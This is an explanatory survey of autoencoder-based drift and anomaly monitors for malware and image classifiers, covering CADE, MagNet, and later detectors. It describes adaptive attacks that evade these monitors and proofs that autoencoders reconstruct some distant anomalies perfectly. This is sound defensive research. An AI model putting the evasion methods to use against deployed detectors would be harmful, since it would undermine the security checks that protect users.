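# Autoencoder-based drift and anomaly detection for classifiers: CADE and related latent-space monitors

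## Background: why classifiers need a monitor, and what an autoencoder provides

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Engineers train it on labelled examples, adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The list does not change after training, even when new kinds of input appear. A malware classifier trained on ten families of malicious software will therefore assign software from an eleventh family to one of those ten. Drift and anomaly monitors are separate programs that run beside a classifier and flag inputs unlike its training data. Many use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it. CADE (Contrastive Autoencoder for Drifting detection and Explanation), published in 2021, is a prominent example from computer security.

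### Why confidence is a poor alarm

Most neural classifiers output a confidence score with each label. Yang, Guo and colleagues argue in *CADE* that low confidence is unlikely to reveal inputs from new classes, because the score relies on the classifier's closed-world assumption that the data in use will roughly match the training data.

The arithmetic shows why. The last layer of the network produces one raw number per class, a logit, and the softmax function turns the K logits into probabilities:

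pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

Softmax probabilities always sum to one and cover only the known classes. Suppose a classifier sorts Android apps into harmless apps, banking trojans, and SMS fraud (apps that secretly send premium-rate text messages). An ordinary game produces logits of 10, 7 and 6, which softmax converts to 93.6% harmless, 4.7% trojan and 1.7% SMS fraud. A ransomware app, of a kind absent from the training data, produces logits of 1, −2 and −3. It matches every class far worse than the game did, but all three logits are lower by the same nine points. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the ransomware is also classified as harmless with 93.6% confidence. An input that fits none of the known classes can therefore still get a high probability for one of them, because it fits the others even worse.

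Moving further from the training data can even raise the confidence. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for networks built on the ReLU, a common component that replaces negative values with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and applies one linear formula in each. Scaling up all the features of almost any input by the same growing factor eventually moves it into a region that extends to infinity, where the gaps between logits keep growing and the confidence tends to 100%. In the example above, doubling the gaps raises the confidence from 93.6% to 99.7%. The theorem assumes features have no upper limit, so it does not directly cover images, whose pixel values are bounded, or malware features that record only presence or absence.

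A more ordinary cause also operates inside those bounds. A network trained to separate cats from dogs learns whatever features distinguish the two, and an airplane may happen to have some of them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, use this example to argue that a classifier is not trained to learn what would set an unknown class apart. They tested 14 image models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, confidence-type scores also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images.

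Confidence still helps to distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) report that it reaches an AUC of 75% to 99% on common image benchmarks. AUC is the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a more suspicious score than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. Methods designed for the purpose typically added only 1 to 5 points. They explain the result partly by the weak response of features tuned to the training classes when the image is unfamiliar, which reduces the logits and therefore the confidence. An older paper, *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), had similarly reported that the probabilities for unfamiliar images were different enough to permit detection but too high to read as confidence. These findings are compatible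 with those of Li and colleagues, because a score can order most pairs correctly and still miss most unfamiliar inputs when the threshold is set to accept nearly all the familiar ones.

The evidence is less favorable for malware. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, trained Android malware detectors on apps from 2021, ran them on later apps up to December 2024, and updated them every month with 400 newly labelled apps. For each month, they measured the share of a detector's mistakes that fell among the 400 apps with the most suspicious scores. Picking 400 apps at random would have caught 11.7% of the mistakes. The sixteen scores they compared caught between 17.2% and 30.6%, so an analyst who reviewed only those 400 apps would have missed at least two thirds of the mistakes. CADE's distance score, one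 of the sixteen, caught 18.0%, so replacing confidence with distance is evidently not enough by itself. However, this is only an indirect test of a monitor meant for new families, because the task was to tell malware from harmless apps and the mistakes were of every kind.

### Drift, anomalies and adversarial samples

Concept drift is a change over time in the data a classifier receives, or in how inputs relate to labels, that makes its training data unrepresentative. Definitions vary in scope. One by Gama and colleagues, repeated in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026), restricts the term to changes in the relation between inputs and labels, while *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) includes any change in the statistical properties of the data. The broader definition suits monitors better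 because a deployed monitor has access to inputs but not labels.

Malware drifts quickly because its developers deliberately change it. According to *Trident* (2026), developers often submit early versions to public scanning services such as VirusTotal, study the results, and change the code until nothing detects it. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) identifies new functions and adaptation to new environments as other sources of change. Harmless software also changes.

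Suppose the three-class Android classifier goes into service in January. In March a gang releases the ransomware app. This is new-class drift, because the app belongs to a class absent from the training data and every label the classifier can give it is wrong. In May the developers of a banking trojan replace its fake login screens with a tool that records the screen. This is in-class drift. The correct label is still one of the three, but the trojan's features have changed since training, so the classifier may mislabel it. Yang and colleagues call these Type A and Type B drift, and designed CADE mainly for Type A.

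An anomaly is an input that does not fit a learned description of normal data, whatever the cause. A harmless app whose download broke off halfway is an anomaly, but if such fragments were just as common before January, no drift has occurred. An anomaly may also be a rare item from the same source as the training data, so Li and colleagues distinguish anomalies from out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different distribution. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) illustrates finer distinctions with cats. If the normal data are cats, a dog is an anomaly in the strict sense, a cat of a rare breed is an outlier, and a cat of a new breed is a novelty. The paper then drops these distinctions because the methods for finding all three are essentially the same. A drifting sample is a single input that a monitor flags, correctly or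 not, as outside the training distribution.

An adversarial sample is an input that someone has altered to make a classifier mislabel it. The trojan's author might add unused code and unneeded permissions, trying combinations until the classifier labels the trojan "harmless" even though it works as before. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) places such inputs under covariate shift, a change in the inputs that leaves the set of classes the same, and reserves semantic shift for the arrival of new classes.

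If the author builds the same padding into every release from June onwards, each release is an adversarial sample, because the author altered it to defeat the classifier. Each is also a case of in-class drift, because a known class now looks different from its training examples. Both terms can apply because the first depends on intent and the second on how the data has changed. The habit of testing malware against VirusTotal suggests that the two often overlap there. With images, however, an attacker can flip the classifier's label with a change so small that the picture hardly moves away from the training data, and only experiments can show whether a monitor detects it.

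Much of the drift literature looks at whole batches. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* uses the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far apart two sets of samples lie. Other tests look for a rising error rate, but they need correct labels immediately, and malware labels typically arrive late. An operator can use a batch test to decide when to retrain, but not to identify the apps responsible. Five ransomware apps among ten thousand barely change a batch statistic, while a slight shift across all ten thousand can change it considerably even if no single app looks odd. The monitors covered here instead give each input a drift score, a number that ranks inputs by how unlike the training data they are, so an analyst can examine the most unusual ones first.

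### The autoencoder and its two scores

An autoencoder consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an input x into a shorter list of numbers z, its latent representation, and the space of all such lists is the latent space. The decoder reconstructs the input from z as x̂. Training adjusts both parts to minimise the average squared difference ‖x − x̂‖² over the training inputs, and it needs no labels. If z were as long as x, the network could copy its input without learning anything about the data. Ruff and colleagues explain that the method assumes normal data fill only a small, structured part of the space of possible inputs, so that a short z can capture what varies among them. With purely linear layers, the best autoencoder recovers the same subspace as principal component analysis, the classical method for summarising data along its directions of greatest variation.

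As a toy example, suppose each app has two features, which in normal apps are always equal and close to 4. An autoencoder with a one-dimensional latent space can learn to store their average, which the decoder then outputs twice.

| Input | Latent value | Rebuilt input | Mean squared error | Latent distance from 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 4 | (4, 4) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 7) | 4 | (4, 4) | 9 | 0 |
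| (40, 40) | 40 | (40, 40) | 0 | 36 |

The last two columns show the two scores a monitor can compute with an autoencoder. Reconstruction error catches (1, 7), which breaks the rule that the features are equal, but misses (40, 40), which follows the rule but is far too large. Distance in latent space catches (40, 40) and misses (1, 7). The split is less clean in real networks, but the scores still differ because reconstruction error reflects the information that compression discarded, while latent distance reflects the information it kept. Anomalies that an autoencoder reconstructs well are also a problem in practice.

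Latent-space monitors commonly base the drift score on a sample's distance to the nearest class centroid, which is the mean latent representation of that class's training samples. An ordinary autoencoder ignores labels, so nothing in its training keeps the classes apart in latent space. CADE adds a contrastive loss, a penalty that pulls same-class pairs together and pushes different-class pairs apart.

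Either score avoids the problem in the softmax example. Softmax probabilities must sum to one across the known classes, but an input can be far from every centroid at once, or be reconstructed poorly whatever class it most resembles. Li and colleagues doubt that describing the training data solves the problem entirely. They argue that asking whether an input is improbable under the training distribution is different from asking whether it more likely came from some other distribution. In one experiment, they deliberately worsened the fit of a statistical model of image features to the training data, and its detection of foreign images steadily improved. They tested density and diffusion models, not plain autoencoders, but using reconstruction error to monitor inputs relies on a similar assumption, that a model of the training data is enough to detect foreign inputs.

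### From a score to an alarm

An operator needs a threshold to turn a score into an alarm, and usually sets it using only normal data, which is convenient because nobody has samples of next year's malware. For example, the operator might score 10,000 normal apps that were not used in training and place the threshold at the value that 100 of them exceed. The monitor will then flag about 1% of future normal apps, as long as they resemble these. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) describes the same practice of fixing the threshold on familiar validation samples. Because this method uses no drifting samples, it controls only the false alarm rate, and the operator can't know how many drifting samples will score below the threshold until some appear.

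The apps must be held out because an autoencoder generally reconstructs its training inputs better than new ones. A threshold based on the training scores would be too low and would flood analysts with false alarms. Researchers may also be tempted to tune the threshold on the test data, which makes their reported results look better. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) list this among ten common pitfalls in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*. They examined 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three of the ten pitfalls in every paper.

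Even a well-chosen threshold becomes outdated, because drift also changes the scores of ordinary inputs. Herzog and colleagues reset their threshold each month using scores from the previous six months, aiming to refer 400 apps to analysts, or 11.7% of arrivals on average. The average share they referred ranged from 8.9% to 23.6%, depending on which score they used.

Evaluations of these monitors often use five measures. When drifting samples are the positives, precision is the share of alarms that are raised by drifting samples, and recall is the share of drifting samples that raise an alarm. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it is low whenever either one is low. The false positive rate is the share of normal inputs that raise an alarm. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and AUC, the area under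 that curve, measures how well the monitor ranks drifting samples above normal ones without depending on a particular threshold. In some of the literature, including the survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues, normal inputs are the positives, which changes what precision and recall refer to.

A false positive rate of 1% sounds small. Suppose 10,000 apps arrive each day and the monitor catches 90% of the drifting ones:

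| Drifting apps per day | Genuine alarms | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 91% | 0.90 |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% | 0.62 |
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% | 0.15 |

The monitor has the same recall, false positive rate and AUC in every row, and only the rarity of its targets changes. If an analyst needs twenty minutes per alarm, the bottom row requires about 36 hours of work a day to find nine apps. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in a network intrusion detector's performance. In an example from a University of Texas at Austin lecture on intrusion detection, 1% of traffic is an attack and the detector is right 90% of the time, so about 92% of alarms are false. This problem doesn't show up in ROC curves. Arp and colleagues show one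 that looks excellent on data with a class ratio of 1 to 100, although precision is too low for many security uses.

For half the alarms in the bottom row to be genuine, the false positive rate would have to fall below 0.1% with no loss of recall. Analysts can also skip the threshold and work down the ranking for as long as they have time, but this works well only if few normal apps score higher than the drifting ones. Published F1 scores also depend on how common drifting samples were in the test set. With the same threshold and error rates, a monitor that scores 0.90 when one app in ten is drifting would score 0.15 when one in a thousand is.

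## MagNet: reconstruction error as a test for adversarial images

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) proposed detecting adversarial images with autoencoders trained only on normal images. MagNet rejects any image that an autoencoder reconstructs poorly. For every other image, it passes the reconstruction to the classifier in place of the original. Earlier detectors learned from examples of particular attacks and performed poorly when the attack changed. MagNet needs no adversarial examples for training and does not modify the classifier.

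### The manifold assumption

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, and almost every such list looks like static. The few that look like handwritten digits resemble one another, and small changes in slant or thickness gradually turn one into another. Researchers therefore often assume that the normal images for a task lie on or near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Meng and Chen also assume that adversarial images very probably lie off this surface, and that an autoencoder trained on normal images learns the surface's approximate shape. The reconstruction of any image should then be close to the surface, so the difference between the image and its reconstruction estimates how far the image is from the surface.

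On this view, a classifier can go wrong in two ways. An image may lie far from the surface, where no label is right but the classifier must still assign one, or just off the surface, where the classifier generalises poorly. MagNet's detectors handle the distant images, and its reformer, which replaces an image with its reconstruction, handles the near ones.

Part of the assumption is true by definition. Meng and Chen count an image as adversarial only if the classifier mislabels it and it does not occur naturally, so every adversarial image lies outside the set of natural images. The definition doesn't specify how far outside, and a detector works only if that distance exceeds the error an autoencoder makes on ordinary images. A low error also doesn't prove that an image is normal. The toy autoencoder described earlier rebuilt (40, 40) perfectly, and Bouman and Heskes later proved that points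 far from the training data can have zero error.

### Two detectors and a reformer

The first detector computes the reconstruction error E(x) = ‖x − x̂‖ₚ, where the choice of norm p determines how the pixel differences are combined into one number. With p = 1, their absolute values are added, while p = 2 takes the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives large differences more weight. Suppose an autoencoder misses each of 784 pixels by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. The L1 error is 7.84 and the L2 error is 0.28. If it misses a single pixel by 1 and gets the rest right, both errors are 1. The first image is therefore more suspicious under L1, and the second under L2. Meng and Chen used one L1 and one L2 detector for handwritten digits and a single L1 detector for colour images.

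Meng and Chen's autoencoder for colour images does not really compress its input. To keep the network from copying that input, they added random noise to the training images and trained it to return the clean versions.

Reconstruction error has a blind spot for small perturbations. An autoencoder loses some detail even in normal images, and a tiny perturbation can disappear within that ordinary variation. The second detector therefore runs the classifier on both the image and its reconstruction and compares the two sets of probabilities, P and Q. For a normal image they should be similar. An adversarial perturbation depends on fine pixel values, and the autoencoder may blur it enough to change the classifier's answer even when the reconstruction error is tiny. Meng and Chen measure the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

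JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where M = (P + Q)/2 and KL(P, M) = Σ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Mᵢ)

It is zero when P and Q agree and grows as they move apart.

Softmax can hide a change in the classifier's output between an image and its reconstruction. Suppose a two-class classifier's logit for the wrong class leads by 20 on the attacked image and by 8 on its reconstruction. Both leads give a probability above 99.9%, so the divergence is only about 0.0001. Meng and Chen therefore divide the logits by a temperature T before applying softmax. With T = 10, the probabilities become 88% and 69%, and the divergence rises to about 0.03. They ran one detector at T = 10 and another at T = 40, because low temperatures worked better on attacks that barely fooled the classifier and high temperatures worked better on attacks that made it confident in the wrong class.

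Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Nowhere to Hide*, built a later detector on the same two scores and needed both to catch two attacks on small colour images. They plotted reconstruction error against output change for each attack. Images from the first attack lay an average L2 distance of 3.8 from the originals. Their reconstruction errors were unusually large, but the classifier's output hardly changed, presumably because so much of the perturbation survived reconstruction. Images from the second attack lay an average of only 0.16 from the originals. Their reconstruction errors looked normal, and most of these images could be detected only by the change in output.

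Meng and Chen set the thresholds on normal validation images, allowing each reconstruction-error detector to reject 0.1% of normal digits or 0.5% of normal colour images, and each output-comparison detector to reject 1%. MagNet rejects an image if any detector flags it, so the three detectors for colour images could together reject up to 2.5% of normal ones.

Images that raise no alarm go to the reformer, another autoencoder, whose output should lie closer to the manifold than its input. If an adversarial perturbation was small, the classifier may then give the correct label even though the attack was not detected.

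### Results against an attacker unaware of MagNet

Meng and Chen tested MagNet on MNIST (small greyscale images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour images of ten kinds of object). The attacker knew everything about the classifier and attacked it as though it had no defence. They used four attack methods. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes the image in a single step, the iterative method takes many smaller steps, and DeepFool moves the image towards the nearest boundary between classes. The fourth and strongest, by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier. Its versions limit the number of changed pixels (L0), the overall distance (L2) or the largest change to any pixel (L∞).

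The table gives the percentage of attack images with a correct outcome for selected attacks. The FGSM and iterative attacks used different strengths on the two collections.

| Attack | MNIST, no defence | MNIST, MagNet | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, stronger setting | 91.1 | 100.0 | 40.5 | 100.0 |
| Iterative L2, weaker setting | 86.7 | 99.2 | 18.4 | 76.3 |
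| DeepFool | 19.1 | 99.4 | 4.5 | 93.4 |
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | 0.0 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 93.7 |
| Carlini–Wagner L∞ | 0.0 | 99.8 | 0.0 | 83.0 |
| Carlini–Wagner L0 | 0.0 | 92.0 | 0.0 | 77.5 |

These figures count an outcome as correct if a detector rejects the image or if the classifier labels it correctly after reforming, so the detection rates may be much lower. The FGSM rows for MNIST are weak evidence for the defense, because FGSM fooled the undefended classifier less than one time in ten. The Carlini–Wagner rows are stronger evidence, since that attack fooled the undefended classifiers every time.

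MagNet reduced accuracy on normal images from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 drop is larger than the permitted false-alarm rate, so the reformer probably also made the classifier mislabel some images it had labeled correctly.

The Carlini–Wagner attack also has a confidence setting. Raising it makes the classifier more confident in its wrong answer but requires a larger change to the image. On CIFAR-10, the reformer was effective against attacks at low settings, and the detectors caught those at high settings. At settings in between, the reformer was less effective and the detectors were not yet reliable, but MagNet still handled more than 80% of the images.

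Meng and Chen did not expect this to hold against an attacker who knew the defence completely. When they ran the Carlini–Wagner attack against the classifier and reformer together, accuracy fell to zero. They argued that no defence could be expected to survive such a "white-box" attacker, and proposed keeping the trained parameters secret instead. In this "grey-box" setting, the attacker still knows the design and the training data. They trained eight reformers and chose one at random for use. An attack on the reformer in use nearly always succeeded, while an attack on a different one left accuracy above 90%. Random choice gave about 81% accuracy, as one would expect if the attacker guesses correctly one time in eight. This result assumes that the attacker prepares for only one reformer, and Meng and Chen had removed the detectors for the test because the attack could not handle them. They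 conceded that their good results might only mean that existing attacks were too weak.

### Adaptive attacks

Later the same year, in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated MagNet with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence as well as the classifier. They stayed within the grey-box setting that Meng and Chen had proposed, so they did not know the defence's parameters. They also took on a harder task than before, since each image had to receive one particular wrong label. The attack succeeded on 99% of MNIST images and 100% of CIFAR-10 images.

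MagNet did force attackers to make larger changes to images, raising the average L2 change needed from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. Such an increase can be enough to justify a defence if the larger changes become visible or hard to make, but Carlini and Wagner considered this one slight.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), the same two researchers defeated ten other proposals for detecting adversarial samples with attacks designed to evade them, so MagNet was not unusually weak. Even an attacker unaware of MagNet could get past it by measuring distortion differently, according to *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018).

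To test a monitor on new malware families, a researcher can collect some, count how many the monitor flags, and hope that the next ones are similar. Adversarial samples are different because an attacker chooses them. A detection rate of 93.7% on images made to fool only the classifier no longer applies once the attacker also tries to avoid the monitor. A result under any one attack gives only an upper limit on how well the defence would do against the best attack, and an adaptive attack may fail because it was poorly designed. A published rate therefore means little without the attacker's assumed knowledge, the size of the permitted change and the false positive rate. Carlini and Wagner recommended that anyone proposing a defence try adaptive white-box attacks on it before claiming robustness, and that those who rely on secret parameters at least test attacks aimed at their own defence.

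### Monitors built on the classifier's features

MagNet's autoencoders model how images look, but an attack works by changing the classifier's response to them. Two later designs try to detect that change more directly.

DAFAR, by Liu, Yi and colleagues (2021), uses a decoder to rebuild the image from the features that the classifier extracts, so it needs no encoder of its own. They reason that an attack has to disturb those features to change the label, and that the decoder will then produce a visibly wrong reconstruction. To check the premise, they compared the features of 1,000 MNIST images before and after perturbation. Random noise moved the features by an average distance of 36. At the same nominal strength, FGSM moved them by 103 and projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterative attack, moved them by 96.

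Liu, Yi and colleagues train the classifier and decoder together, adding the reconstruction error to the usual penalty for wrong labels. Using their method with an existing classifier would therefore mean retraining it, although they describe the decoder as a plug-in. They then subtract the reconstruction from the image and give the difference to a second autoencoder, trained on these differences for normal images. This second autoencoder can detect an unusual pattern of errors as well as a large total error. As in MagNet, images that pass the test go back to the classifier in reconstructed form.

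DAFAR caught every FGSM image on MNIST, with false alarms on 0.16% of normal images. On CIFAR-10 it caught all of them at most attack strengths but missed some of the weakest, and false alarms rose to 3.49%. However, these attackers did not know that the monitor existed. The DAFAR paper calls this a grey-box attack, but MagNet's grey-box attacker knew the defence's design, so DAFAR faced a much easier test. Liu, Yi and colleagues justify the choice by arguing that attackers on commercial software can rarely learn everything about it, and they report no adaptive attack.

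Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders*, leave the classifier untouched and train a separate autoencoder at each of several hidden layers. Each autoencoder's reconstruction error measures how far the layer's output is from the manifold of normal outputs, and its latent norm, the length of the latent vector, measures how unusual the output's position is within that manifold. Training also pushes the latent vectors of normal inputs towards a standard bell-shaped distribution, so few normal inputs have very long latent vectors.

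Wójcik and colleagues found that reconstruction error was much more informative than their latent measure for adversarial images. As the perturbation grew, the images moved away from the manifold faster than they moved along it. CADE uses a different latent measure, distance to a centroid, which needs its own adversarial tests. The researchers also found that FGSM showed up in early layers, while stronger attacks often looked normal until the last layers, so a monitor at the input would have had little evidence of them.

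The method worked better when it was trained on examples of the attack it had to detect. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, a version trained on examples of that attack reached an AUC of 95% to 98% across six combinations of network and image dataset, while a version trained only on normal data reached 62% to 90%. The second range is the relevant one for an operator who does not know which attack to expect. The main experiments used five standard attacks aimed at the classifier, none of them adaptive. The researchers caution that claims about attacks they did not test may not hold.

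### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

MagNet has performed poorly in recent tests, even against attacks not designed to evade it. Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, measured how accurately it separated normal from adversarial CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy ranged from 44% to 81% over thirteen attacks, and for seven of them it was below 50%, roughly what guessing achieves on an even mixture. The result also depended on the classifier. Against PGD, MagNet's F1 was 0.78 with one common network but 0.01 with a vision transformer, a newer design, which means it caught almost nothing. Liu, Zhao and colleagues had earlier reported an average detection rate of about 7% for MagNet on CIFAR-10. They also reported that doubling the strength of FGSM raised MagNet's detection rate from 3% to 100%, so an attacker could avoid detection by using a weaker attack.

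These results call for some caution, because both papers propose a rival detector and count only detection, without the reformer's help. Liu, Zhao and colleagues also compare their own 96% at a false positive rate of 10% with MagNet's 7% at a false positive rate below 1%, which is not a fair comparison. Still, both evaluations found that reconstruction error on raw pixels misses many attacks. The detector by Kaul and colleagues, which does not use an autoencoder, exceeded 95% on twelve of the thirteen attacks and fell to between 84% and 90% under adaptive attacks. The adaptive attackers knew the design but not a secret key, so the detector's resistance depends partly on secrecy, as MagNet's did.

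Other work examines where the reconstruction error falls rather than how large it is. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) describes a network traffic monitor that computes the share of the error in the features recording the time between packets. A high share raises an alarm, because one known attack alters only those features. This is a sensible response to that attack, but it gives up MagNet's aim of assuming nothing about the attacker, and altering other features would not produce the same signature. Attackers can also target the error itself. In the related task of recognising AI-generated images, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) showed that invisible changes can shift reconstruction error enough to make fake images pass as real.

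*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) tests a method closely related to DAFAR and the layer-wise autoencoders. It trains small networks to rebuild a classifier's intermediate features from its final ones. Normal images give fairly even errors across the layers, while attacks often produce a spike at one or two. A second score, similar to MagNet's output comparison, measures how much the classifier's output changes when the image is slightly transformed. Against attackers unaware of the monitor, the combined score reached an AUC of 99.99% on AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, and 96% on Square, an attack that works without access to the network's internals.

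Yun and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the monitor and limited each pixel change to 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. They counted an attack as successful if the classifier mislabelled an image it had previously labelled correctly and the monitor did not detect it. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, the system withstood only 21% to 23% of these attacks. Accepting false alarms on a quarter of normal images raised the figure to between 44% and 54%, compared with about 19% for two earlier detectors at that setting. One reason for the advantage is that changes that fooled the classifier usually made the reconstruction score more suspicious. The attacker therefore had to balance fooling the classifier against avoiding detection, but could still do both most of the time.

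The monitor did better when it was paired with a classifier that had itself been trained on adversarial images. The combined system withstood more than 93% of the attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate. The classifier probably accounts for much of the improvement, because the two earlier detectors also improved when they ran beside it, from about 19% to 75% and 93%.

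## Bouman and Heskes: anomalies that an autoencoder reconstructs well

Like many autoencoder monitors, MagNet's first detector assumes that a network that has learned to reconstruct normal data will reconstruct everything else badly. Training penalises poor reconstructions of normal inputs but does not constrain how the network handles other inputs. In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, Bouman and Heskes (2025) proved that the simplest autoencoders give zero reconstruction error to some inputs arbitrarily far from the training data. They then found similar failures in small non-linear networks and in an image autoencoder. They assumed that the training data contained no anomalies, which is the favourable case because an autoencoder can easily learn to reconstruct any anomalies it trains on.

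### The proof for linear models

The argument starts with principal component analysis (PCA). Each input x is a row of n numbers, with the average of the training data subtracted. PCA keeps the d directions in which the data vary most as the columns of a matrix V. The columns are perpendicular and have length one, so VᵀV is the identity matrix I. PCA encodes x as the d numbers xV and decodes them by multiplying by Vᵀ, which gives the reconstruction x̂ = xVVᵀ.

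Now choose any d numbers c and build the input a = cVᵀ. This point lies on the flat surface that the retained directions span, which is a line if d is 1 and a plane if d is 2. Its reconstruction is

â = aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a

because the VᵀV in the middle equals I. The error is exactly zero whatever numbers c contains.

It remains to show that a can be far from all the training data. If p is the point on the surface nearest to a training input x, Pythagoras gives

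‖x − a‖² = ‖x − p‖² + ‖p − a‖²

so a is at least as far from x as it is from p. The training set is finite, so its nearest points cover only a limited patch of the surface. Moving a outwards from the edge of that patch takes it away from all of them at once, and it can go as far as one likes. Real training inputs rarely lie exactly on the surface, so they usually have some error. A monitor that ranks inputs by reconstruction error would therefore call this remote point more normal than the data it learned from.

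In a linear autoencoder, the encoder and decoder each multiply by a matrix. The best encoder is VC, where C is some invertible matrix, and the matching decoder is C⁻¹Vᵀ. The two Cs cancel, leaving VVᵀ again, so the same proof applies. Adding constant terms to the layers does not help. Bouman and Heskes show that the best constants only subtract the average of the data and add it back at the end.

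### What each score misses

The toy autoencoder described earlier stores the average of two features and outputs it twice. Suppose normal inputs now have the form (t, t), with t between 1 and 3. Their latent values then also run from 1 to 3, centred at 2.

| Input | Latent value | Rebuilt input | Mean squared error | Latent distance from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3), normal | 3 | (3, 3) | 0 | 1 |
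| (100, 100) | 100 | (100, 100) | 0 | 98 |
| (4, 0) | 2 | (2, 2) | 4 | 0 |
| (102, 98) | 100 | (100, 100) | 4 | 98 |

As before, each score misses an anomaly that the other catches. Reconstruction error misses (100, 100), the remote anomaly from the proof. Latent distance misses (4, 0), because the encoder maps every pair of features that adds up to 4 exactly to the latent centre. A linear encoder from 784 pixels to two latent numbers would map a 782-dimensional set of images to each latent point, so many anomalies could land on the centre. A monitor that uses only latent distance when testing, as CADE does, can miss anomalies like (4, 0).

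Using both scores would catch all three anomalies in the table but could still miss others. If normal inputs formed only two clusters, around (1, 1) and (3, 3), the point (2, 2) would belong to neither, yet it would have zero reconstruction error and lie at the centre of the latent values. A monitor could detect it only by its distance to the nearest cluster, and the clusters would have to be tight.

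### Beyond the edge of the data

Practical autoencoders are nonlinear, but many use ReLU units, which leave positive values unchanged. For data on the diagonal, a ReLU autoencoder can use the same weights as the linear one, plus a constant that keeps its hidden unit positive for every training input. The unit is also positive at (100, 100), so the error there is still zero.

For larger ReLU networks, Bouman and Heskes offer an intuition instead of a proof. Past the edge of the training data, the network can behave like a linear one, much as in Hein and colleagues' argument about confidence. However, the encoder and decoder may not match there, so the reconstruction error can grow slowly with distance, and the blind spot may eventually end.

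Bouman and Heskes tested this on two-dimensional data consisting of a single cluster, a pair of clusters, or a noisy banana-shaped curve. Each cluster had 100 points, and most of the networks had one latent number and five units in the layers on either side of it. They counted a mean squared error below 0.1 as near-perfect reconstruction.

With ReLU units and a single cluster, they found a region well outside the data that the network reconstructed almost perfectly, with lower error than in much of the area occupied by normal points. In the opposite direction, the encoder and decoder no longer matched, but errors were still worryingly low. The banana-shaped data produced even larger regions of this kind, including with a deeper network. With two clusters, the network also reconstructed points in the empty space between them.

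Sigmoid units, which level off for large positive or negative inputs, did better. With one cluster, the region of good reconstruction ended roughly where the data did. With two clusters, a band between them had lower reconstruction error than many, though not all, normal points. Deep networks with sigmoids are also hard to train, so replacing every ReLU is not an easy fix.

### Constructed digits

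Bouman and Heskes next trained a convolutional autoencoder, a type suited to images, on the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7 from MNIST. It compressed each image to two numbers, so they could search the whole latent space on a grid. They decoded each grid point into an artificial image, passed that image through the full autoencoder, and measured the reconstruction error.

One point beyond the normal latent values decoded into a shape that shared some features with the training digits but resembled none of them. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error for any normal training image was 8.47. A second autoencoder, trained on 0s and 1s, had a small low-error region where the two classes met. An image from there mixed features of both digits and had an error of 0.022, against a minimum of 1.61 for normal images. (Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so errors above 1 can't be averages per pixel. They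 are presumably sums.)

The comparison favours the constructed images because the decoder generated them and so can produce every detail in them, whereas a real handwritten digit has details that two numbers can't store. The results prove that the autoencoder can reconstruct some anomalous images well and that an attacker with access to it could find them, but not that such anomalies are common in practice.

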